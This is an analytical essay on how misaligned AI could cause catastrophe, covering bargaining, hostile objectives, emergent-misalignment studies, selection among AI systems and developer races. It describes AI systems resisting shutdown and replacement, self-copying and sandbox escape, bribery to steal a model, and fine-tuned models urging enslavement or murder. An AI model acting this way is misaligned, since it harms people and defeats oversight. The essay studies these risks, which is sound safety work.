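Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should have the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already do. A buyer and a seller who don't trust each other face a small prisoner's dilemma, since each does best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back. A court removes the temptation to cheat by making cheats pay damages. An AI might then sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power, and both would be better off.

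No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no one would be left to bring a case if the promise were broken. The hope is that many small trades would together become worth more than a war. If trade added 100 a year to each side's payoff, then after 20 years peace would be worth more than a surprise attack. Trade could also reduce the pressure to attack before power shifts. In the earlier example, if trade added 0.2 to next year's prize, people could get up to 1.4 by waiting and would no longer need to attack.

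However, trade could make things worse if the AI spent its earnings on becoming stronger. Because of this risk, Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI should keep its rights only if it doesn't use its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They also think an AI that needs only money to become dangerous would already be hard to control, since it could persuade people to help it or copy itself elsewhere. That may be true, but a legal bank account would surely make it easier for the AI to become dangerous.

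The rights also don't remove the danger that one side attacks out of fear. Once trade is valuable enough, peace is a stable outcome, but so is mutual attack, because neither side wants to be peaceful alone. Salib and Goldstein accept this and think that legal rights could help each side to expect peace from the other. Trade between countries may have a similar effect, but it doesn't guarantee peace. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914.

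The proposal also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell even if machines were better at everything, because a very capable machine would have more valuable work to do than maintaining its own servers. Yudkowsky's point about horses and their hay applies here too, and Salib and Goldstein agree that the rights they propose would do little good if people cost more to keep than their work was worth. They hope that a powerful machine short of energy would build fusion reactors instead of taking energy from people. But abundant fusion power could cause problems of its own, as in the example of the overheated Earth.

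### Cooperating or keeping away

Many examples support the more optimistic view that powerful parties with clashing goals mostly cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily there. People who dislike jellyfish swim elsewhere. Rival companies usually look for new customers instead of trying to destroy one another, and even criminal gangs often divide up territory.

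Greater intelligence needn't make war a machine's best option. It would make killing people easier, but it would also make it easier to trade with them or avoid them. We can't tell which would be easiest just from knowing that a machine is very capable. This fits Fearon's theory, in which war is a failure to find a better option.

The comparison with animals has two weaknesses. First, we see many peaceful arrangements between species partly because the species that fared worst have died out. Second, jellyfish can't switch people off or build something that could defeat them. If they could, people might not think it was enough to swim somewhere else.

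A more capable machine may also have more reason to replace people than to cooperate with them. Soares suggests that people keep cows partly because they can't yet take a cow apart and make something more useful from the pieces. A machine that could do this to people would have less reason to keep them as partners, though its reasons for avoiding them might not change.

Even if most misaligned systems would be peaceful, one capable exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten such systems each had an independent 95% chance of remaining peaceful, the chance that all ten did would be only about 60%. The peaceful ones might help stop an attacker, but they would need a reason to.

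### When one side is much stronger

As the AI gets stronger, it has less reason to settle. The most it will give up to avoid war is its chance of defeat plus its losses from fighting, with those losses measured as a share of the prize. In the first example, this was 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 of the prize. If its chance of winning is 0.999 and its losses from fighting are 0.001, it will give up no more than 0.002.

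That might still be enough to keep people alive, since the sunlight that reaches the Earth is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. People would still have to be able to threaten some loss, however small, and the AI would have to believe that fighting them was riskier or would take more resources than sparing them.

Goldstein doesn't apply his theory to machines that are dramatically stronger than people. The losses from a conflict shrink as the difference in power grows, and he says that such theories don't apply to people who step on anthills. Someone who lays a patio over an anthill doesn't estimate the ants' chance of winning, and the ants couldn't offer a deal that would persuade the person to move the patio.

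## Systems whose objective is harm

An AI system could harm people without competing with them for resources if its objective counted their suffering or death as a gain. Alexander Turner calls an objective like this an "evil" reward function. The system would be like a pest controller, who doesn't want the soil or anything the ants eat, and may even find ants interesting, but whose job ends only when they are dead. A person laying a patio would be just as happy if the ants moved next door, but a pest controller would follow them.

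The argument that such a system could cause a catastrophe has three premises:

1. The system is able to kill most people, or to take control from humanity permanently.
2. Something directs that ability at people.
3. People's defences fail.

A catastrophe follows from these premises, though none of them involves anything that people and the system both need. As with the industrial plant, any struggle would result from what the system was already doing.

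This case comes closest to a true zero-sum game, even though the two sides pursue none of the same things. Suppose the machine's payoff is people's payoff with the sign reversed. In the earlier example of a war over a prize, people could expect 0.3 from fighting, so they would reject any settlement worth less than 0.3 to them, and the machine would reject any settlement worth more to them. Ordinary enemies can both gain by avoiding a wasteful war, but this machine gains from the waste.

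### People who choose the aim

The simplest way for an AI system to acquire a harmful objective is for someone to give it one. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) describes ChaosGPT, a program built on a language model, which somebody instructed to eradicate humanity, establish global dominance and seek immortality. It looked into nuclear weapons and tried to enlist other AI systems, but it did not achieve its goals. Its instructions mixed harm with a competitive motive, since dominance means beating everyone else.

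Armies choose harmful objectives too, usually because of a dispute with other people. A landmine doesn't compete with the person who steps on it, and it can go on killing long after the dispute that led an army to lay it is over. An autonomous weapon could likewise kill people without competing with them for anything. The machine therefore doesn't have to be a rival, but competition somewhere may still be necessary. The same is true of automated systems that escalate a conflict between states.

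Some killers don't seem to be competing with anyone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800 by releasing a poison on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to the paper, the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. If that is right, a group with that motive and a capable enough AI system could cause a catastrophe without any rivalry.

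The people behind the attack wanted to end the world, but they killed 13 people. The worry is that AI could supply some of the competence they lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create a new pathogen, and argue that the risk of a disaster grows in proportion to this number. If one person in a million wanted to kill everybody, we would expect 0.03 such people among the 30,000 specialists, but 3 if AI assistants gave three million people the same ability.

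The calculation assumes that the newcomers are as likely as the specialists to want to commit mass murder, but nobody knows whether they are. It also assumes that defences stay the same, although AI could improve those as well. Most violent people want to hurt particular enemies, not everyone, including themselves, but one exception might be enough to cause a catastrophe if the other premises held.

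### A reversed sign

An objective can also become harmful by mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a small example that occurred at OpenAI while researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books cheerfully.

People read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. A second model learned from their choices to give any continuation a reward, *r*. Training on the reward alone tends to produce high-scoring gibberish, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting from ordinary text. The language model was supposed to maximise *r* − *βK*, where *K* measures how far it had drifted from the original model and *β* is the weight of the penalty.

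A change to the code then reversed the sign of the whole reward, including the penalty for strange text. The same bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, so the two reversals cancelled out and the penalty still worked as intended. Without the second reversal, the model would usually have produced gibberish, because the penalty would have become a bonus for strange text. Instead, it learned to maximise −*r* − *βK*, which meant writing the worst text it could in fluent English. The instructions had told people to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

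The mathematics shows why the result was so extreme. Under the correct objective, the best possible model produces each continuation with a probability proportional to *ρe*^(*r*/*β*), where *ρ* is the probability of the original model producing it. The bug changes this to *ρe*^(−*r*/*β*). The table applies both formulas to invented numbers, with *β* = 0.5.

| Continuation | Original chance | Reward | After correct training | After the bug |
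|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 50% | 1 | 98.2% | 0.3% |
| Gloomy | 49.9% | −1 | 1.8% | 14.3% |
| Offensive | 0.1% | −5 | almost 0% | 85.4% |

Offensive text rises from one in a thousand continuations to more than four in five, because people had rated it worst. Gibberish is very rare in both cases, because the original model almost never produced it.

In 2022, another group of researchers reversed an objective on purpose. They took a system for designing medicines, which normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic, and changed it to reward them instead. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that the system proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The researchers published the result as a warning. It shows how easily someone can redirect such a system, but nobody made or tested the molecules, so it doesn't show that they would have worked as predicted.

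In both cases, the system already had an accurate measure of what people wanted to avoid. Reversing the sign of an objective that doesn't refer to people would be much less dangerous. For example, a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would start destroying them, which people would find annoying but could survive.

The obvious remedy for an incomplete objective is to include people's welfare, but this also gives a sign error something to reverse. If a bug turned a weight of 0.2 on people's payoff into −0.2, the machine with three actions would do no more harm than an indifferent one. If the bug turned 0.5 into −0.5, the machine would choose the spiteful action, which would score 10.5 against 10 for full output. A machine that gives more weight to people's payoff can therefore do worse things to them after an error. This is a poor reason to leave their welfare out, because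 the indifferent machine ruins them without any error.

Sign errors are often easy to spot. Anyone who had read a page of GPT-2's output that night would have stopped the training, and the paper suggests giving the people who rate the text a way to stop it. GPT-2 could not plan to deceive people, but a more capable system might understand that they would correct it if they saw its aim, and might behave well until they could no longer do so.

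A reversal can also come from the training data, even when the code has no errors. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Researchers trained it further on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one. Its preferences then reversed in seven other subjects too. Such a reward model could pass its preferences on to every system it helped train, although a quick check on ordinary questions should reveal the reversal.

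### Hostility that nobody asked for

Researchers had already seen something similar in language models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow thing badly could make it hostile in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, with sample answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about.

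The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans and that a user fed up with her husband could hire a contract killer. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* gives a figure of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

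Betley's group also trained two control models. One learned from secure code written for the same tasks. The other learned from the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Apparently, the flawed code alone was not enough, and it mattered whether supplying it betrayed the user.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), complicates this result. They asked the teaching version of GPT-4.1 questions worded like its training examples, and 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate for the teaching version of GPT-4o stayed close to zero.

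Another experiment diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When an instruction asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 25% for GPT-4o and 43% for GPT-4.1.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't test prompts about fishing would have judged the model safe.

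### Why the hostility spreads

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. One model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so they concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it in some form. They found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

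This suggests that the model is imitating a villain from its training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern caused a model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

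Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model becomes a different character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the training data. Answers tended to be more evil when the question was closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment even though the content stayed the same.

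Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also use the model's activity before the harmful training to predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. This result and Li's fit the fishing example well. They don't entirely rule out that the model is playing a villain, since it might do so only in situations that resemble its training.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation, that the training wears away the model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues found it in models that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

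The size of the effect is also in doubt. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 harmful datasets. They measured the increase in bad behaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a model that misbehaved 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards would score 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, although the training method may have altered too little of the lowest-scoring model to change its behaviour. After training on the insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers to the original study's eight questions rounded to 0.00.

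Claims that this misalignment can be cured also need care. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a cured model could relapse when the good and bad answers were matched in length. In their earlier tests, 40 good examples had seemed to cure a model and even protect it from further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones.

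### From hostile answers to mass harm

Most of these experiments collected single answers to short questions, and another model decided which answers were misaligned. A model that says AI should enslave humanity hasn't made a plan to do it, and one that suggests a bank robbery is giving terrible advice rather than attacking humanity. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often read too much into results like these.

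A plan also requires consistency. If each step of a ten-step plan had an independent 20% chance of being hostile, all ten would be hostile about once in ten million attempts. But the steps of a real plan wouldn't be independent. A cue that made the first step hostile might still be there for the other nine, so the true figure could be far higher, and we can't use short questions to measure how much higher.

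Harming people on a large scale also takes competence, and Domingues and colleagues found that every model became less coherent on average after the harmful training. Scores rose least on questions about weapons of mass destruction, where no model scored above 0.176. But hostility doesn't always make a model less capable. The model with the poisoned fish recipes did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness.

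Even a competent and consistent system would have to act in the world to cause harm. A program can list molecules it predicts to be toxic, but a mass killing would require someone to make and spread them without being stopped. Defenders would also have their own AI systems. If those were copies of the same hostile model, though, a fault in its training would affect them all at once, whereas one murderous person doesn't usually make everyone else murderous.

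### Harm compared with indifference

Objectives drawn at random would be indifferent to people far more often than they would call for harming them. Any objective that leaves people out is indifferent, but one that calls for harm has to include people and give their welfare a negative weight.

Developers train language models on text about people and reward them for answers that people like, so any objectives the models acquire are likely to involve people. A small change might then make such an objective harmful, and emergent misalignment is the best evidence for this. But none of the emergent misalignment experiments compared how often training produces hostility with how often it produces indifference. They might also miss indifference, because an indifferent model might answer every question well.

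Testing before release should remove more hostile systems than indifferent ones, except for systems that are hostile only when something triggers them. Hostile answers are easy to notice, and a developer who sees them will probably fix or scrap the model. Indifference is harder to notice while the system has no reason to sacrifice anyone.

It would do nothing about people who want a harmful system. According to Pulzo, Josep Curto, a data specialist who took no part in Betley's study, told reporters he was less worried that AI would "want" to do harm than that it would become an extremely effective tool for malicious users.

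A machine that aims to cause harm is probably less likely than an indifferent one, but it would be worse. An indifferent machine might leave some people alone. A machine that aimed to kill people would use resources to find the last survivors, and one that aimed to make them suffer might keep them alive. If a hostile machine were a hundredth as likely as an indifferent one and its victims' fate were ten times as bad, it would add a tenth as much to the expected harm. At the same likelihood, it would add ten times as much as the indifferent machine for someone who thinks endless torture is a thousand times worse than death.

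## Natural selection and competition among developers, states and AI systems

A hostile machine can get its aim from a person, a bug or a set of training examples. Animals got their aims from evolution, which has led many species to fight over territory and status. Some people find it reassuring that machines didn't evolve, while others think machines are starting to. Even if a machine has no drive to compete, competition among companies, armies or AI systems can harm bystanders.

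### Whether a drive to dominate has to evolve

Tony Zador and Yann LeCun's Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* led to the 2019 argument about the coffee robot. It describes intelligence as a means of reaching goals that doesn't supply goals itself. Zador and LeCun argue that natural selection gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

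Elephants are one of their examples. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Both sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so the difference in behaviour must come from what each gains by winning.

This is a good reason not to infer a wish to dominate from intelligence alone, but it doesn't show that such a wish can arise only through evolution. Somebody can tell a machine to seek dominance, as ChaosGPT's user did. A machine might also copy the wish from people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imagined social media system that learned by imitating human behaviour and so picked up the desire to survive that had evolved in people. It realises that people might shut it off, so it uses a bribe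 and a slightly threatening robot to get an employee of another company to steal a more capable system for it.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that a language model trained on human writing shows only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares its undying love shows only the appearance of romantic feelings. An animal can gain from deception because it affects how many descendants the animal leaves, but whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies.

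Boudry accepts that the appearance alone can be worrying. Whether an armed robot is only playing a part would make little difference to someone facing it. But it might matter for predicting what the robot does next, because a machine that is only playing a part could stop acting that way when the situation changes.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* makes the stronger claim that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves without human help and keep getting better at it. This may be true if "succeed" means replacing humanity as one species replaces another. But the program that starved the town's pumps didn't need to copy itself to do so.

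### Selection among AI systems

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument before criticising it. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection happens whenever individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet these conditions because they differ, some do better than others, and people keep and copy features of the successful ones. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents best help them beat their rivals, and he thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

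"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the system wants to win. When a male lion kills another male's cubs, their mother is soon ready to mate again, so he fathers more cubs of his own. He needn't know or care that the killing has this effect.

Suppose a company runs many copies of a customer-service program, and 1% of the copies have a quirk of warning managers that replacing those copies would be risky. The warnings get them copied 10% more often than the others in each round of copying. The ratio of quirky copies to ordinary ones grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so the quirky ones are in the majority after 49 rounds, even though nobody chose the quirk.

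If the company inspects its programs and deletes a fifth of the quirky ones in each round, it multiplies the ratio by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the quirk gradually disappears. Deleting just over 9% of them each round would be enough.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that he neglects who or what does the selecting. Lewontin's conditions apply to dog breeding as well as to wolves, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness fits blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. They think AI development is more like domestication, because people control reproduction. For example, GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

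Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select the deadliest AI systems while keeping full control over which ones it copied.

AI development also differs from biological evolution in how variation arises. Evolution mostly makes small changes, whereas engineers can redesign a system from scratch. Inheritance differs too, because AI companies borrow ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier products. Boudry and Friederich think this borrowing mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection. But it could also spread a harmful trick, if the trick made products more successful and other companies copied it without understanding it.

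A trait that systems don't inherit can't build up this way. If the company trained a new program for each round and the quirk didn't carry over, the quirky share would start at 1% every time.

Inspection works only if the inspectors can recognise the trait. If one copy in 100,000 had a version of the quirk that they couldn't detect, it would keep its 10% advantage, and its descendants would be the majority after about 121 rounds. Boudry and Friederich point out that an agent that deliberately hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That argument doesn't apply to the undetectable quirk, which arose by chance and then spread because inspectors removed its competitors. They also say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect developers to miss a trait that builds up over many generations. That seems right for traits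 that show up in ordinary use, but less so for traits that appear only in unusual situations.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that current trends could soon produce AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it.

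Ecosystem evolution already happens inside closed experiments. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such experiments have produced parasitic programs, including some that live off other parasites.

The dispute is partly about how close AI development is to natural selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects a coding program from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests whether the new version is useful. Müller and colleagues thought that such methods were "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replied that people had chosen the coding benchmarks used as tests, so people still decided which programs would reproduce.

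Müller and colleagues also thought the comparison with domestic animals was too comforting. Farmers breed cows for milk, which doesn't affect whether people can control them, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which is largely what lets people control other animals. Boudry answered that chess computers have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about whether people could control a system that can write software, spend money and send messages.

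AI systems also have more than one breeder. A developer may select for obedience, while platforms that use its models select for engagement and criminals select for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry says this is normal in domestication, since thousands of breeders produced the different kinds of dog. He also says that varied preferences make it less likely that one selfish type will take over. If users select for addictiveness, he blames the harm on their desire for profit, as with cigarettes. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, similarly objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems, because engineering gives people a different kind of responsibility.

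These points about blame are fair and suggest that competition between people might matter more than competition between machines. But they are less reassuring than they seem, because a system that someone selected for its ability to break into computers could do great damage whether or not anyone called it selfish.

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that AI systems reproducing in the wild, which he calls going "feral", would be hard to eliminate. Any imperfect method of deleting them would favour those best at escaping it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects an arms race rather than the end of the world. People have been in an arms race with computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

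The comparison with parasites is weak because a parasite usually needs its host, whereas machines may eventually stop needing people. Boudry acknowledges that humans are an exception to his pattern, having driven several species of large animals extinct. He thinks feral AI systems would differ from prehistoric hunters because domesticated AI would oppose them. That opposition would help if the domesticated systems were at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

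In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they had made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They accepted that evolution hadn't caused this, but said that such copying could make uncontrolled evolution possible. For selection to occur, the copies would still have to differ in ways they could pass on.

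A commenter on one of Boudry's essays thought his argument was already out of date, because OpenAI models had broken out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, these models were still domesticated, since OpenAI decided which ones to train and release. But domesticated models can still do harm when they escape their developer's control.

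The two sides are closer on policy than on the urgency of the threat. Müller and colleagues say that when experts disagree about a risk that might include the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that excessive caution also harms people, such as those who died of air pollution because their countries rejected nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

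A regulator would have to know which systems the ban covered. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) says that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be difficult to use until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, reports that Müller and colleagues want absolute, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Such control would be hard to reconcile with models that anyone can download and modify.

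### People as bystanders

Competition could also kill people who aren't taking part in it. Critch and Tsimerman describe an "unintentional omnicide", in which nearly everyone dies although nobody aims to kill them. In their scenario, robots become common, gain legal rights in many places and take over almost all paid work. They become the main producers and buyers of goods, and people become a small minority of consumers and voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earn more than crops, so they replace farms. Pollution that is poisonous to people but harmless to machines increases in some regions, and most people eventually starve.

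The loss of farmland in this story is rivalry over resources, while the pollution is a side effect. Neither requires robots that want people to lose. But when some people protest violently, the robots kill them "as pests". These killings are intentional responses to a threat, so "unintentional" describes the starvation better than it describes the whole story.

Suppose a field can produce $1,000 worth of grain or $3,000 worth of electricity. If owners of such fields switch to solar panels, food becomes scarcer and the price of grain rises. If people have enough money, the price keeps rising until grain pays better than electricity, and some fields go back to farming. If people have no income, the price can't rise that far, and they starve. A law protecting farmland or a modest pension for everyone could prevent the famine, so this scenario requires people to lose political power as well as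 their jobs.

In Critch and Tsimerman's military scenario, robots and cheap solar power make countries more self-sufficient, so trade gives them less reason to keep the peace. They hand control of their borders to huge fleets of drones, with automatic rules for when to attack. Leaders tighten the rules to look tough, and each automatic counterattack crosses another of the enemy's boundaries. Calling off the drones would be difficult and would make a leader look weak. The war spreads until it kills almost everyone, and the machines can go on fighting as the people they were defending die.

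Whether fighting escalates depends on how large each side's response is relative to the attack before it. If each side answers every attack with one 20% larger, the fortieth response is almost 1,500 times the size of the original attack, but if each response is 20% smaller, the fighting soon dies out. One side can stop the escalation by holding back enough. For example, if one country multiplies each attack by 1.5 and the other by 0.6, the fighting shrinks by 10% with every pair of responses.

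Critch and Tsimerman classify the deaths in this scenario as intentional. They follow the legal doctrine that someone who means to kill one person and kills others as well is guilty of murdering them all. But deaths in a neutral country would be a side effect of a contest between other parties.

### Losing influence without a war

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if AI improved only gradually and no group of machines planned a takeover. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. People can reliably buy a cup of coffee because they have money, and they usually have money because they can do useful work.

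If AI does work more cheaply than people, less money goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. Competition speeds this up. A company that requires human approval may lose to one that lets AI decide, and investors will prefer the second company. Young people also have less reason to spend years learning a job that a machine may soon do.

A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less need to keep its citizens satisfied than one that depends on their labour. Citizens might vote for laws that protect their jobs, but companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think these effects would reinforce each other, so people couldn't rely on one institution to correct another.

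People might not notice at first that they are losing influence over the economy, because they could be getting richer. Suppose their income doubles while the part of the economy run by AI grows a hundredfold. They can buy more manufactured goods than before, but they have much less influence over what the economy produces. If AI businesses then bid up the prices of land, food and energy tenfold, people can afford only a fifth as much of these necessities as before. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "relative" disempowerment and the inability to meet basic needs "absolute" disempowerment. Relative disempowerment is a catastrophe if it is permanent, and absolute disempowerment could kill most people.

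The argument relies heavily on competition between companies and between states, but it doesn't require the AI itself to be competitive. People might also let AI make their decisions because it is easier, which could have some of the same effect. But without competition, a business that preferred human managers could keep them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is questionable because a society in crisis might stop building data centres or chip factories. The assumption is less of a problem for the version in which the economy continues to flourish. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that institutions currently serve people well enough to correct their mistakes. If this is wrong, much of their argument needs re-examining.

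Another difficulty is that if people own the AI companies, the profits still go to people, and shareholders can decide how to spend them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may work too fast and at too large a scale for people to supervise, so formal ownership might not give them much control. Even if it did, most people own few shares. If a thousand owners controlled everything, that would be terrible for everyone else, but machines wouldn't have taken control from all of humanity. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, makes a related distinction between a cruel dictator losing control of a society and a democracy losing it.

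### Races between developers

Competition could also lead a company to release a dangerous system before testing it properly. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 10,000 uses. A company that runs 50,000 independent tests has less than a 1% chance of missing it. If the company stops after 1,000 tests because a rival has launched, the chance of missing it is about 90%. Customers would then trigger the fault about 100 times in a million uses.

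In a simplified version of the company's choice, its system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause a catastrophe, and six more months of testing would reduce this to 1%. The first company to release such a system earns $10 billion, and the second earns $2 billion. The company counts a catastrophe only as the loss of these earnings. A company without a rival loses $0.5 billion by waiting, except where the table shows otherwise.

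| Situation | Expected earnings if it releases now | Expected earnings if it tests first | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $9.0 billion | $9.4 billion | Tests |
| A rival is about to release | $9.0 billion | $2.0 billion | Releases |
| A rival is about to release, but buyers will pay $8 billion for a tested system and only $4 billion for an untested one | $3.6 billion | $7.9 billion | Tests |
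| No rival, but waiting loses $1 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.9 billion | Releases |
| No rival, but the company thinks the present risk is only 2% | $9.8 billion | $9.4 billion | Releases |

In the second row, the race makes the company accept ten times the risk. Its rival's system might be flawed too, but that lowers both figures in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice. The company would test despite the race if it treated a catastrophe as a further loss of more than $78 billion. Legal liability could have this effect, but only for smaller accidents.

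The third row resembles the history of aviation. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safe flights and governments regulated them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to erode its safety standards.

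Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than either. Engineers know well how a nuclear reactor can fail, whereas a general AI system could cause harm in too many ways to list, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich don't think this would make AI selfish. They may be right, but an unselfish system can still have the kind of flaw described in the table.

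Some evidence suggests that competition currently encourages safety work. In 2026, Boudry cited Will Rinehart's argument that AI companies are racing towards better alignment, because newer models score higher on alignment tests and the pressure to release them gives companies a reason to develop better alignment tools. Buyers want models that follow instructions, but they can reward only the kinds of safety they can see, and Müller and colleagues warn that testing a complex system's behaviour may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. Airline passengers learn from crashes that kill a few hundred people, and the industry survives to make improvements, but AI buyers could not learn in this way from a fault whose first serious failure killed most of humanity.

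Competition affects when a company releases an AI system and how carefully it tests it, but it needn't change the system's objective. An untested system might be as indifferent to people as an industrial plant. Competition can also shape the objective, as when an army trains a system to defeat another army's system. That system then has something like a competitive motive, though it might be indifferent to civilians.

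The last two rows of the table involve no race. A lone developer could still release a flawed system because its owner was impatient or because it underestimated the risk. A developer without rivals would usually lose less by waiting, so a catastrophe might well be less likely. But customers who distrusted the system would have no alternative, and no other company's AI would be available to help stop it. A monopoly also wouldn't prevent selection among AI systems, since the quirky customer-service programs all belonged to one company.

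## The conjecture that catastrophes come from seeking power

A machine could cause a catastrophe by polluting people's air, taking their energy, disarming them or hunting them down. Alexander Turner suspected that most of the danger comes from incentives to seek power. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), he proposed that "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

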